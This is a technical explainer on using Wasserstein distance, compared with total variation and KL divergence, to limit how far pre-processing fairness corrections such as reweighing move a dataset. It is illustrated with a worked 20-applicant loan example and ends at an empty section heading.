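# Using Wasserstein distance to limit how far a fairness correction moves a dataset

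## Fairness corrections to training data and the cost of moving a distribution

Banks and employers train machine-learning models on records of past decisions. If those decisions favoured one group over another, a model trained on them will usually favour the same group. Researchers try to reduce this bias by correcting the data before training (pre-processing), building a fairness condition into the training (in-processing), or adjusting the outputs of a finished model (post-processing).

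Corrected records no longer describe exactly what happened, and after a heavy-handed correction a model may learn relationships that do not hold among real applicants. The Wasserstein distance measures how much the correction changes the data. If we picture a dataset as sand heaped over a map of possible records, the distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work depends on how much sand is moved and how far. Someone who wants fairer data can then look for the correction that takes the least work among those that are fair enough.

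### Why correct the data and not the model

The main reason is that one dataset often serves many users. Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues (2023), in *Fair WASP*, point out that the person who maintains a dataset is often not the person who trains a model on it, and that several teams may train several models on the same records. A correction to the data reaches all of them at once, and whoever makes it needs no knowledge of the models to come. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, divide the roles in a similar way. In their example an advertising network holds profiles of web users, and a credit card company wants to decide which cards to show them. They place the duty of fairness on the network, so that nobody has to trust the card company. (Their remedy is a rule for classifying people, not a corrected dataset, but the division of labour is the same.)

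Pre-processing also has a practical advantage over in-processing, which requires rebuilding or retraining the model. Huang, Tang and Chang (2024) note in *AdapFair* that many companies find this too intrusive and that it can be infeasible for a large pre-trained model. They also caution that a correction made without regard to the eventual model can adjust the data more than necessary and reduce accuracy by an unpredictable amount. Xiong and colleagues judge that none of the three approaches clearly outperforms the others, so the case for correcting the data depends mostly on who holds the data and who will use them.

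The holder of a dataset can correct it in three ways:

- **Weight the records.** Each record gets a number that says how much it counts in training, and the record itself stays as it was. If the weights are whole numbers, this amounts to deleting some records (weight 0) and duplicating others (weight 2 or more).
- **Alter the records.** The holder changes feature values, such as income or education, or changes the recorded outcomes.
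- **Replace the records.** The holder publishes a synthetic dataset in place of the real one. *Fair Wasserstein Coresets* (2023) is an example: its output is a set of weighted artificial records that stay close to the original data.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys current work of all three kinds. Weighting has the advantage of leaving every record unchanged. Xiong and colleagues, with European and American data rules in mind, note that altering a customer's or patient's attributes may be unethical or even illegal in finance and healthcare. Keeping a second, altered copy of a large dataset is also expensive.

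### Demographic parity among 20 loan applicants

Any correction needs a target. The most widely studied one is demographic parity, also known as statistical parity: the favourable outcome must be equally frequent in every group. Write D for the sensitive attribute, the characteristic such as sex or race that defines the groups, and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 the favourable one. For two groups A and B the condition is

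$$P(Y=1 \mid D=A) = P(Y=1 \mid D=B).$$

The condition can apply to a dataset, where Y is the recorded decision, or to a model, where Y is the model's prediction. Pre-processing imposes it on the dataset. A model trained on that dataset may not satisfy the condition, so the model needs its own test.

In an invented example, a lender has scored 20 loan applicants, ten from each group, and no two applicants in the same group have the same score.

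| Group | Refused at scores | Approved at scores | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 | 0.6 |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 8, 9 | 0.2 |
| Both | | | 0.4 |

The lender used the same cut-off for everyone, approving applicants who scored 8 or more. Group B's scores are four points lower, so the approval rates still differ by 0.4. Demographic parity counts this difference as a disparity because it compares outcomes regardless of the reasons for them.

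The standard complaint against parity between groups, made by Dwork and colleagues, is that it is not enough on its own, because a decision can satisfy it and still be blatantly unfair to individuals. Suppose that, among the 20 applicants, the lender approved the six in group B with scores 0 to 5 and refused the two with scores 8 and 9. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 0.6, so parity would hold exactly, but the lender would have refused two people who scored higher than everyone it approved in group B.

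In practice, people rarely demand exact parity. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) gives the usual relaxed form, in which the distance between the two groups' outcome distributions may not exceed a tolerance ε. The right ε depends on the application and on policy, and setting ε = 0 can reduce accuracy more than is reasonable. With only two outcomes, a natural choice of distance is the gap in approval rates, which is 0.4 here.

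### Transport plans and their cost

In a dataset of n records, each record starts with weight 1, so it holds a share 1/n of the total mass. With 20 applicants that share is 0.05. A correction by weighting gives record i a new weight θᵢ. The weights still add up to n, so the record's new share is θᵢ/n. Records with weights below 1 have lost mass, and those with weights above 1 have gained it.

A transport plan is a table that accounts for the change. It has a row for each record in the original dataset and a column for each record in the corrected one, and the entry $P_{ij}$ is the mass that moves from record i to record j. Mass on the diagonal stays where it is. Everything that was at record i has to go somewhere, and record j has to end up with its new share:

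$$P_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{\theta_j}{n}.$$

Moving mass in this sense does not edit anybody's file. One applicant counts for less in training and another counts for more.

Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, trace the idea to a 1781 memoir in which Gaspard Monge asked how to carry a pile of sand into a ditch at the lowest cost. In Monge's version, all the sand from one spot had to go to one place. In 1942, Leonid Kantorovich allowed it to go to several. Weighted data need this freedom. If one record's weight falls from 1 to 0 while two others rise from 1 to 1.5, the first record's weight has to be split between the other two.

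Many plans can produce the same corrected dataset, and some are wasteful. To compare them one needs a ground cost c(i, j), the price of moving one unit of mass from record i to record j. The Wasserstein distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_c = \min_{P} \sum_{i,j} c(i,j)\, P_{ij}.$$

When the ground cost is itself a distance, the result is called W1. A distance here must be zero between a record and itself, positive between any two different records, the same in both directions, and never greater than the total distance through a third record. Peyré (2025) proves in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* that W1 then has these same properties as a distance between distributions.

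For the 20 applicants, let the ground cost be the difference in score, plus 1 if the outcome differs, plus 10 if the group differs. In symbols, for records with scores s and s′, outcomes y and y′, and groups d and d′,

$$c = |s - s'| + \mathbf{1}[y \ne y'] + 10 \cdot \mathbf{1}[d \ne d'],$$

where the bold 1 equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. This cost passes all the tests for a distance. The prices in it are judgements. They make a different outcome as serious as one point of score, and they make it very expensive to shift mass from one group to the other, which would change how much of the dataset each group makes up. Somebody else could defend other prices and would get other distances.

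### A near move and a far move

Suppose the lender's data team wants to raise group B's approval rate. It deletes one refused applicant's record from group B and duplicates the record of the approved applicant with score 8. Group B then has three approvals among ten records, a rate of 0.3, whichever refused applicant's record the team deletes.

Suppose first that the team deletes the applicant with score 7. The mass moves one point up the scale and its outcome changes from refused to approved, so each unit moves a distance of 1 + 1 = 2. The team moves 0.05 units of mass, so W1 is 0.05 × 2 = 0.10.

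If it deletes the applicant with score 0 instead, the mass has to move eight points. The transport cost is 8 + 1 = 9 per unit of mass, so W1 is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. Another plan carries out the same correction by moving every refused applicant's mass up one point, from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on until the mass at 7 moves to 8. The first seven steps each cost 1 per unit and the last costs 2, which again totals 9. More than one plan can therefore achieve the minimum cost.

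The common alternative to W1 is the total variation distance, the share of mass that differs between two distributions p and q:

$$TV(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

In each correction, one record loses 0.05 and another gains 0.05, so both corrections have a total variation distance of ½ × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. But the first raises the mean score in group B from 4.5 to 4.6, while the second raises it to 5.3 and removes the only applicant in the dataset with a score of 0.

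Total variation is also a transport cost. Chewi and colleagues explain that it comes from assigning a cost of 1 to a move between any two different points, however far apart. Under this cost, a score of 0 is as close to 8 as a score of 7 is. Peyré shows that, on a finite set of records, W1 is at least the total variation distance times the smallest ground cost between two different records, and at most the total variation distance times the largest. (Peyré leaves the factor ½ out of total variation, so it appears in the inequality instead.) Among the 20 applicants, the smallest ground cost is 1, between neighbouring scores with the same group and outcome. The largest is 24, between the approved applicant with score 13 in group A and the refused applicant with score 0 in group B. A total variation distance of 0.05 is therefore compatible with any W1 from 0.05 to 1.20.

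One advantage of total variation over W1 is that it doesn't require choosing a ground cost, which sets how much each change to a record counts. A careless choice can make a harmful correction look small under W1.

### Distance between groups and distance from the original

Papers on fairness use the Wasserstein distance for two different purposes, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

Many fairness papers measure the Wasserstein distance *between the groups*. They compare the distribution of scores, features or predictions in group A with the distribution in group B, and treat a large distance as a large disparity. Huang and colleagues use it this way when they train a transformation of the input data to bring a classifier's outputs for the two groups closer together. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) measures disparity as the average distance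 over all pairs of groups. Dwork and colleagues show that individual fairness, the rule that similar people must get similar treatment, guarantees parity between two groups only if the distance between the groups is small.

The other purpose is to measure the distance *from the original dataset* to the corrected one. This distance does not measure how unequal the groups are, since an unchanged dataset has a distance of 0 no matter how unfair the decisions in it are.

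The two earlier corrections show how much these measures can differ. The third column below compares group A's scores with group B's, at a cost of 1 per point. The fourth compares the corrected dataset with the original under the full ground cost.

| Dataset | Gap in approval rates | W1 between the groups' scores | W1 from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Score 7 deleted, score 8 duplicated | 0.3 | 3.9 | 0.10 |
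| Score 0 deleted, score 8 duplicated | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.45 |

Deleting the 0 is better for someone who wants the groups' scores to look alike, while deleting the 7 is better for a data team that wants the same approval rates with the least disturbance to the data. An instruction to choose the correction with the smaller Wasserstein distance must therefore specify which two distributions to compare.

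*Optimal Pre-Processing to Achieve Fairness and Its Relationship with Total Variation Barycenter* (Farokhi, 2021) uses both distances, but measures them with total variation instead of Wasserstein. The distance between the groups' input data limits how unfair any model's predictions can be, and the distance between the original and corrected data limits how much a model's usefulness can change. Farokhi therefore minimises the second distance while keeping the first below a threshold. The paper's stated reason for using total variation is that it requires much less computation. However, total variation doesn't distinguish near moves from far ones, as the deleted 7 and the deleted 0 show.

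Limiting a correction means limiting the corrected dataset's distance from the original. Earlier reweighting methods met the fairness condition but, according to Xiong and colleagues, gave no guarantee about how much the weights changed the data as a whole. Their method, FairWASP, minimises W1 from the original dataset subject to demographic parity within a tolerance. They want this distance to be small because, by a duality theorem, W1 also limits how much the average of any function can shift between the two datasets, provided the function changes only gradually between similar records.

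## What a small distance guarantees about a model trained later

People often want to know averages over a dataset's records, such as the mean score, the approval rate, or a model's average error. If a function varies only gradually between similar records, shifting weight a short distance hardly changes its average.

The Lipschitz constant makes "gradually" precise. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two records z and z′,

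$$|f(z) - f(z')| \le L \cdot c(z, z').$$

L is the most that f can change per unit of ground cost. Among the 20 applicants, L is 1 for the score, because two applicants whose scores differ by three points are at least 3 apart. L is also 1 for the outcome, which is coded as 0 or 1.

### Duality between moving mass and comparing averages

Write p for the original dataset, q for the corrected one, and $E_p f$ for the average of f over p. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality is the theorem that

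$$W_1(p,q) = \max_{\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le 1} \left( E_q f - E_p f \right).$$

W1 is therefore the most that the average of a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can differ between the two datasets. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, dividing the function by L and applying the theorem shows that its average differs by at most L·W1.

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) interpret the theorem in economic terms. The owner of a pile of dirt needs it rearranged, and a haulier offers to buy dirt where there is too much and sell it back where there is too little, at prices given by the function f. The owner accepts only if the mark-up between any two places is no more than the owner's own cost of moving the dirt between them. Under that restriction, the haulier's highest possible profit equals the owner's lowest possible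 transport cost.

Half of the proof takes one line. The rows of a transport plan P add up to the original shares and its columns add up to the corrected shares, so for any f with a constant of at most 1,

$$E_q f - E_p f = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,[f(j) - f(i)] \le \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, c(i,j).$$

This holds for every plan, including the optimal one, whose transport cost is W1, so the difference for any such function is at most W1. Proving that some function reaches this bound is harder. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) contains a short proof, which starts with a haulier who has separate lists of buying and selling prices and replaces both lists with a single Lipschitz function that earns the haulier at least as much.

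For the lender's two small corrections, the score plus the outcome is a function that reaches the maximum. Deleting the refused applicant with score 7 and duplicating the approved one with score 8 replaces a value of 7 with a value of 9. That record holds 0.05 of the mass, so the average rises by 0.10. Deleting the refused applicant with score 0 instead replaces a value of 0 with 9, and the average rises by 0.45. These increases equal the costs of the two transport plans, which proves that no other plan has a lower cost.

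The limit applies to averages over the whole dataset, and averages within a group can move further. Deleting the 0 raises the mean score of all 20 applicants by 0.40, which is within the limit of 0.45, but it raises group B's mean by 0.80 because group B has half the records and all of the movement. If a correction made for a small minority moved only that group's records, and the group had one per cent of the dataset, averages within it could shift by up to 100 times L·W1.

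### From averages to a trained model

The average that matters most for training is a model's loss, a number that measures how badly the model's prediction misses the recorded outcome. Let $R_p(m)$ be the average loss of model m on the original data and $R_q(m)$ its average loss on the corrected data. Suppose the loss has Lipschitz constant L for every model under consideration. Let $m_q$ be the model with the lowest loss on the corrected data, and $m_p$ the one with the lowest loss on the original. Then

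$$R_p(m_q) \;\le\; R_q(m_q) + L W_1 \;\le\; R_q(m_p) + L W_1 \;\le\; R_p(m_p) + 2 L W_1.$$

The first step keeps the model $m_q$ fixed and replaces the original data with the corrected data, which by duality changes the average loss by at most L·W1. The second step holds because $m_q$ is the best model on the corrected data, so $m_p$ cannot have a lower loss there. The third step returns to the original data with $m_p$ fixed, which adds at most another L·W1. A model trained on the corrected data therefore has a loss on the original data at most 2·L·W1 above the best possible. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) uses the same argument to prove a more general result that allows for sampling error.

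With L = 0.1 and W1 = 0.5, the limit is 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1. For the lender's two corrections, the same L gives limits of 0.02 and 0.09. Whether 0.1 is small depends on the loss. Under squared error, a model that predicts a 0.4 chance of approval for all 20 applicants, without using their scores, has an average loss of 0.24. A perfect model would reduce that loss by 0.24, so a limit of 0.1 is about 40% of the largest possible improvement.

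The factor of 2 is often larger than necessary. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) write the limit as L·W1 plus the gap between the best attainable losses on the two datasets. Kuhn and colleagues show that this gap is at most L·W1, so the total is at most 2·L·W1. But if the best attainable loss is the same on both datasets, the gap is zero and the limit is L·W1.

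An example used by Li and colleagues shows that this part of the limit cannot be made smaller. A model consists of one number x between 0 and 1, and its loss at a data point z is |1 − xz|, which has a Lipschitz constant L of 1. If all the training data lie at z = 1, training picks x = 1 and the loss is 0. On data that all lie at z = 1.5, that model has a loss of 0.5, while x = 2/3 would have a loss of 0. The excess loss is therefore 0.5, which equals the distance the data moved. The excess loss can also reach the full 2·L·W1, but only when two models have equal loss on the corrected data and their losses move in opposite directions on the original data.

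The derivation assumes that training finds the model with the lowest loss on the corrected data. If the trained model's loss is 0.02 above that minimum, the limit rises by 0.02. Both averages are also over records the lender already has, so a limit for future applicants must also account for the distance between that sample and the population of future applicants.

Loss on the original data is an odd way to judge a fairness correction, because it measures agreement with the lender's past decisions, including whatever made the data team want to correct them. A correction that works should produce a model that disagrees with some of those decisions. So 2·L·W1 limits how much the correction can increase that loss, but checking whether the model's approvals become more equal requires a separate test.

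### Conditions on the ground cost and the loss

The loss depends on the recorded outcome as well as the features, so the ground cost has to count differences in both, and in group too if the model uses it. If the data team counted only differences in score and group, two records that differed only in outcome would be at distance 0. Almost any prediction is closer to one outcome than to the other, so the loss would differ between the two records, and no finite L could bound that difference.

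Measuring the distance between the features alone has the same defect, since swapping the outcomes of two applicants leaves the features unchanged. *Fair Wasserstein Coresets* proves that the distance between the features and groups alone is never more than the distance between the full records, so a limit on the distance between full records also covers functions that do not involve the outcome.

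Giving differences in outcome a low weight makes W1 smaller but does not improve the guarantee. Suppose a model gives applicants with scores of 7 and 8 the same 0.9 chance of approval. Under squared error, its loss is 0.81 on the refused applicant with score 7 in group B and 0.01 on the approved one with score 8. The losses differ by 0.80 and the ground cost between the two records is 2, so L must be at least 0.4, well above the 0.1 assumed earlier. The team could raise the weight on a different outcome from 1 to 7. The two records would then be 8 apart, and this pair would require an L of only 0.1. But the W1 from moving mass between them would rise from 0.10 to 0.40, so 2·L·W1 is 0.08 either way.

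Some losses have no usable constant. The 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, jumps at a model's cut-off, however short the step across it. A decision tree's predictions can jump at every split, so its loss can too, whichever loss is used. The bound therefore covers neither case on a continuous scale. Weighting only shifts mass among existing records, so one could compute a constant over those records alone. The nearest two of the 20 applicants are 1 apart, which would make the constant 1. However, if a tree may split anywhere, the resulting limit is never tighter than one based on total variation distance, so there is no benefit from using the distances between records. The lack of coverage matters in practice because people often train on a smooth loss and then report the error rate, and the bound applies only to the smooth loss.

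Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, has a Lipschitz constant below 1 only while its weights are small. *Fair Wasserstein Coresets* gives it as an example of a classifier with a constant below 1, without that condition. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, show that the S-shaped curve it uses has a constant of exactly 1/4, where some earlier papers had put it at 1. The constant of the whole model is a quarter of the length of its weight vector, so it exceeds 1 once that length exceeds 4.

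If logistic regression is trained on the 20 applicants without a penalty on large weights, no finite L covers all the models it might reach. The lender's single cut-off separates approvals from refusals perfectly, so a steeper curve always fits the data a little better, and the curve keeps steepening as training goes on.

### Neural networks

A neural network applies its layers in sequence, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) explains how to compute this product. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, whose constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. The nonlinear functions between the layers usually have a constant of at most 1.

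The product is often a gross overestimate, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two layers, so no known method is fast in every case. Their own method, SeqLip, partly accounts for the mismatch between neighbouring layers. In an idealised case with five layers, it lowers the estimate by a factor of about 100, which they describe as the best improvement one can hope for.

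Suppose each of five layers can at most triple a distance. The whole network can then multiply a distance by at most 3⁵ = 243. For the lender's larger correction, with a W1 of 0.45, the average output could shift by up to 109. If the network's output always lies between 0 and 1, even a limit 100 times smaller, about 1.1, would be useless, because the average can't shift by more than 1 anyway. The multiplier can be much smaller for a network trained with explicit limits on its weights, but the publisher of a corrected dataset can't control how others train on it.

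*Fair Wasserstein Coresets* uses the SeqLip constant in its Proposition 2.1. The proposition concerns networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone. For a network g with K layers, applied to features x and group d, it gives

$$\left| E_q\, g(x,d) - E_p\, g(x,d) \right| \le L_K\, W_1(p,q),$$

where $L_K$ comes from the network's weights. The paper presents this as a limit on the difference in "downstream performance". But g(x, d) is the network's output, and the recorded outcome appears nowhere on the left-hand side. What the inequality limits is the change in the average prediction.

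A model's average prediction can be right while most of its predictions are wrong. Suppose a network approves the eight lowest-scoring of the 20 applicants and refuses the rest. Its average output is 0.4, the same as the lender's approval rate, but it disagrees with the lender on 16 of the 20.

The proposition also compares one network on two datasets, not two networks that somebody trained on different data. To get from there to a statement about training, one has to combine the network with a loss, price the outcomes, and go through the three steps above. Those steps need a single L that covers every network the trainer might end up with. The class of all K-layer networks has no such constant, since doubling the last layer doubles the output, so the trainer must also cap the weights. (The proof in the paper handles one network at a time, where the problem doesn't arise.)

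### Total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Total variation distance gives a guarantee that doesn't need a Lipschitz constant. If the loss always lies between 0 and some maximum M, then moving a share of the mass can change the average loss by at most that share times M:

$$|R_q(m) - R_p(m)| \le M \cdot TV(p,q).$$

The same three steps give a bound of 2·M·TV on the excess loss. This bound holds for the 0–1 loss, decision trees and networks of any size. It follows from the same duality, using total variation's ground cost, which is equal for every pair of distinct points. The table below compares the guarantees for the lender's two corrections, with M = 1.

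| Correction | TV | W1 | 2·L·W1 with L = 0.1 | 2·L·W1 with L = 0.4 | 2·M·TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 7 deleted, score 8 duplicated | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Score 0 deleted, score 8 duplicated | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

When the ground cost is a distance, an optimal plan can leave in place all the mass that the two datasets share, so W1 equals the total variation distance times the average distance that the moved mass travels. The Wasserstein guarantee is therefore tighter than the total variation guarantee when L times that average distance is less than M. With L = 0.1, this holds for distances below 10, which includes both corrections. With L = 0.4, it holds only below 2.5, so the Wasserstein guarantee is tighter for deleting the 7, where the distance is 2, but not for deleting the 0, where it is 9.

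A data team that knows both L and M can combine the two guarantees by capping the ground cost at M/L, the distance at which the loss could have changed by its full range. Any longer move then counts as M/L. The capped cost is still a distance, and the resulting guarantee is never worse than either of the others.

Kullback–Leibler divergence is another common way to compare a reweighted dataset with the original:

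$$KL(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Like total variation, KL divergence depends only on the weights. Both of the lender's corrections give one record twice its original share and another record none, so both have a divergence of 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07. Pinsker's inequality, under which total variation is at most √(KL/2), then gives a limit of about 0.37 on the excess loss. This is much looser than the 0.10 that comes from total variation directly, and a limit obtained through Pinsker's inequality can never be tighter than the direct one. If p and q are swapped in the formula, the divergence becomes infinite as soon as the team deletes a record. The main advantage of KL divergence is the information it gives about the relation between features and outcomes.

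### The relation between features and outcome

Xiong and colleagues warn that if weights change the data a lot, a model may fail to learn the correct P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given an applicant's features. This is a reason to keep the distance small that goes beyond average loss. The warning is reasonable, but it does not imply that a small W1 protects P(Y|X). Xiong and colleagues do not claim to have proved that it does, and they offer duality only as a "theoretical intuition" for expecting similar performance.

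A relation can change completely where data are scarce. Suppose a larger lender has 1,000 records, ten of which belong to applicants in group B with a score of 7. Five of the ten were approved. The data team gives the refused applicants a weight of 0 and the approved ones a weight of 2. The probability of approval at that score in group B rises from 0.5 to 1. But only 0.005 of the mass has moved, all of it from refusal to approval, which are a distance of 1 apart, so W1 is 0.005.

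No distance between whole datasets can rule this out, because ten records in 1,000 hardly affect any of them. Such a distance can at most limit the average change in P(Y|X) across all records. Kullback–Leibler divergence does this. By its chain rule, the divergence between two datasets is the divergence between their features plus the average divergence between their conditional distributions of outcomes, so that average cannot exceed the total. With total variation, the average change in P(Y|X) is at most twice the distance between the datasets.

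W1 doesn't limit even the average. Chemseddine, Hagemann and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Conditional Wasserstein Distances with Applications in Bayesian OT Flow Matching* with two pairs of points. In one distribution, half the mass has x = 0 and y = 0, and the other half has x = 1 and y = n. The second distribution swaps the x values, so y = n goes with x = 0. Moving each half by one unit of x turns one distribution into the other, so W1 is 1 however large n is, but the y value at each x has changed by n. (The paper uses x and y the other way round.)

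Weighting alone can do the same thing. Suppose half of a lender's applicants score 7.50 and half score 7.51, all in one group. Half of the applicants at each score were approved. The data team keeps only the approved applicants at 7.50 and the refused ones at 7.51, and doubles their weights. This moves half of the mass by 0.01, so W1 is again 0.005, but the total variation distance is 0.5. P(Y|X) is now wrong for every applicant, because the probability of approval has changed from 0.5 at both scores to 1 at 7.50 and 0 at 7.51.

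This doesn't contradict the guarantee about loss. A model with a small Lipschitz constant must give nearly the same prediction at 7.50 and 7.51, so it will still predict about 0.5 for both, which is correct. A decision tree can split between the two values, and it would then learn a rule that was never true of the lender's applicants, but the W1 guarantee doesn't cover trees.

An appendix to *Fair Wasserstein Coresets* relies on the claim that the distance between full datasets limits the distance between the conditional distributions of the outcome. It cites a theorem by Kim, Lee and Paik, but Chemseddine and colleagues refute that theorem with their example. They also show that the claim becomes true if a transport plan may not move mass between different values of x and both datasets have the same distribution of x. The lowest transport cost then equals the average distance between the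 conditional distributions.

For a lender, that rule would require every combination of score and group to keep its total weight, so weight could move only between approved and refused applicants with the same score and group. The 20 applicants include no such pair, so the rule would forbid every correction.

The difficulty is more general than these 20 applicants. Group B's approval rate is

$$P(Y=1 \mid B) = \sum_x P(x \mid B)\; P(Y=1 \mid x, B),$$

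so a correction that raises it must change either the mix of applicants in group B or the way their features relate to the outcome. Which of the two is cheaper depends on the prices in the ground cost. For the 20 applicants, weighting can change only the mix, because each score in each group has a single outcome. Deleting the 0 moves the data four and a half times as far as deleting the 7, and at every score that remains it leaves P(Y|X) just as it was.

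## Measuring how far ordinary reweighting moves the data

The best-known rule for weighting a dataset towards demographic parity ignores the applicants' features altogether. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call it reweighing. A record from group d with outcome y gets the weight

$$w(d,y) = \frac{P(d)\,P(y)}{P(d,y)}.$$

The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and outcome if the two were independent, and the denominator is the share that actually have them. Records with a combination that is rarer than it would be under independence therefore get more weight.

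Half of the 20 applicants are in group A, and the lender approved 40% of all applicants. If approval were independent of group, approved applicants from group A would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the dataset. They make up 0.3, so each gets a weight of 0.2/0.3 = 2/3. The other three weights are calculated the same way.

| Group and outcome | Records | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
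| A, approved | 6 | 2/3 | 4 |
| A, refused | 4 | 3/2 | 6 |
| B, approved | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B, refused | 8 | 3/4 | 6 |

Both groups now have an approval rate of 0.4, and neither their sizes nor the overall approval rate has changed. Kamiran and Calders want the overall rate to stay the same because favourable outcomes are often limited, as when a bank has only so many loans to give.

### The distance that reweighing covers

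Each of the four combinations gains or loses two records' worth of weight, or 0.1 of the total mass. Two gain weight and two lose it, so the total variation distance from the original dataset is 0.2.

To find W1, follow the mass. In group A, 0.1 of it moves from approved applicants, whose mean score is 10.5, to refused ones, whose mean is 5.5. That is five points on average, plus 1 for the change of outcome. In group B the same amount moves the other way, from a mean of 3.5 to a mean of 8.5, and again travels an average distance of 6. W1 is therefore 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. (Duality confirms that no plan is cheaper. Take the score plus the outcome in group B, and 14 minus that sum in group A. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its average rises by exactly 1.2.)

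The mean score in group A falls from 8.5 to 7.5, and in group B it rises from 4.5 to 5.5. These unintended shifts happen because the formula uses only group and outcome, so a borderline case gets the same weight as a clear one. In group B, the refused applicant with score 7 was one point short of approval and the one with score 0 was eight points short, yet both their weights drop to 3/4. In group A, the applicant with score 13 loses as much weight as the one with score 8.

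At a distance of 1.2, the guarantee about later models is too weak to be useful. With L = 0.1, the limit on the extra loss, 2·L·W1, is 0.24, which equals the total loss of the model that predicts 0.4 for everybody. A later model could therefore be as bad as that one and still satisfy the guarantee.

Kamiran and Calders also describe a second method, preferential sampling, for training procedures that can't use weights. It aims at the same four totals but reaches them by deleting and duplicating whole records, starting with those nearest the boundary between approval and refusal. A preliminary model ranks the records to find that boundary. If it ranks the 20 applicants by score, the method deletes the approved applicants with scores 8 and 9 from group A and duplicates the refused ones with scores 7 and 6. In group B, it deletes the refused applicants with scores 7 and 6 and duplicates the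 approved ones with scores 8 and 9.

The approval rates are again both 0.4, with a total variation distance of 0.2. But the moved mass now travels an average distance of 3 instead of 6, so W1 is only 0.6. The minimum for these approval rates is 0.5. The group means hardly change and are now 8.1 and 4.9.

Kamiran and Calders started at the boundary for a different reason. They thought discrimination was most likely to have decided the close cases, and their experiments support the idea. On census records of 48,842 people, the best combinations of accuracy and parity came from preferential sampling and a related method that changes borderline outcomes. Reweighing did reasonably well, but not as well as these two. With preferential sampling, the gap between how often one decision tree predicted high incomes for men and for women shrank from 16.5 percentage points to 3.3, and the tree's accuracy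 fell from 86.1% to 84.3%.

### Whether earlier reweighting really gives no guarantee

Xiong and colleagues complain that earlier reweighting came with no guarantee. This seems fair if they mean that the papers don't promise one, but it is too strong if they mean that no guarantee can be known, because reweighing is a counterexample.

For two groups and two outcomes, the total variation distance of reweighing has a simple formula. Write g for the original gap in approval rates. Group A's approval rate exceeds the overall rate by P(B)·g, so each of the four combinations gains or loses P(A)·P(B)·g of the mass, and

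$$TV = 2\,P(A)\,P(B)\,g.$$

For the lender this is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, as before. Since P(A)·P(B) is at most 1/4, reweighing moves at most half the gap in mass. The data team can work this out before computing any weights.

The same expression, 2·P(A)·P(B)·g, appears in Kamiran and Calders's paper as a lower bound on lost accuracy. A classifier that agrees with every recorded decision must lose at least this much accuracy to reach parity while approving the same number of people overall. So the mass that reweighing moves equals the smallest share of past decisions that the classifier must contradict to reach parity, which is four of the lender's 20.

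Other methods don't have so neat a formula, but any limits on the weights also limit the total variation distance. If the weights average 1 and all lie between a and b, the distance is greatest when every record sits at one of the two extremes, which gives

$$TV \le \frac{(1-a)(b-1)}{b-a}.$$

The lender's extreme weights of 2/3 and 2 give a limit of 0.25, compared with an actual distance of 0.2. Once the weights exist, anyone with the original records and a ground cost can compute W1 directly, as above.

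Reweighing doesn't let a team choose the distance. It aims at exact parity and produces one set of weights, which determines the distance. A team could add a crude control by going only part of the way from the original weights to the new ones. Halfway weights would be 5/6, 5/4, 3/2 and 7/8. They would halve the gap in approval rates to 0.2 and, compared with full reweighing, halve total variation to 0.1 and W1 to 0.6. But preferential sampling closes the whole gap with the same W1 of 0.6, so stopping halfway limits how far reweighing moves the data without making it less wasteful.

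It also doesn't account for how far apart the records are. If every approved applicant had scored two points more, the counts wouldn't change, so the weights and the total variation distance would stay the same, but W1 would rise from 1.2 to 1.6.

Total variation also misses how much weight reweighting can place on a few records. The weight formula simplifies to P(y)/P(y|d), which grows without limit as an outcome becomes rare in a group. If groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, with 790 approvals in A and ten in B, each of the ten approved records in B gets a weight of 40, and together they hold a fifth of the total mass. Anything unusual about those ten people then becomes a major feature of the data. The total variation distance is 0.39, well under its maximum of 0.5, and does not reveal this concentration. If group B had no approvals at all, the formula would divide by zero.

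People who use reweighing from a software package may not be told what it is meant to achieve. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, checked the online documentation of AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit, and found no statement of which fairness notion its version of reweighing serves or whether it guarantees anything about fairness.

### Limiting the change by Kullback–Leibler divergence or entropy

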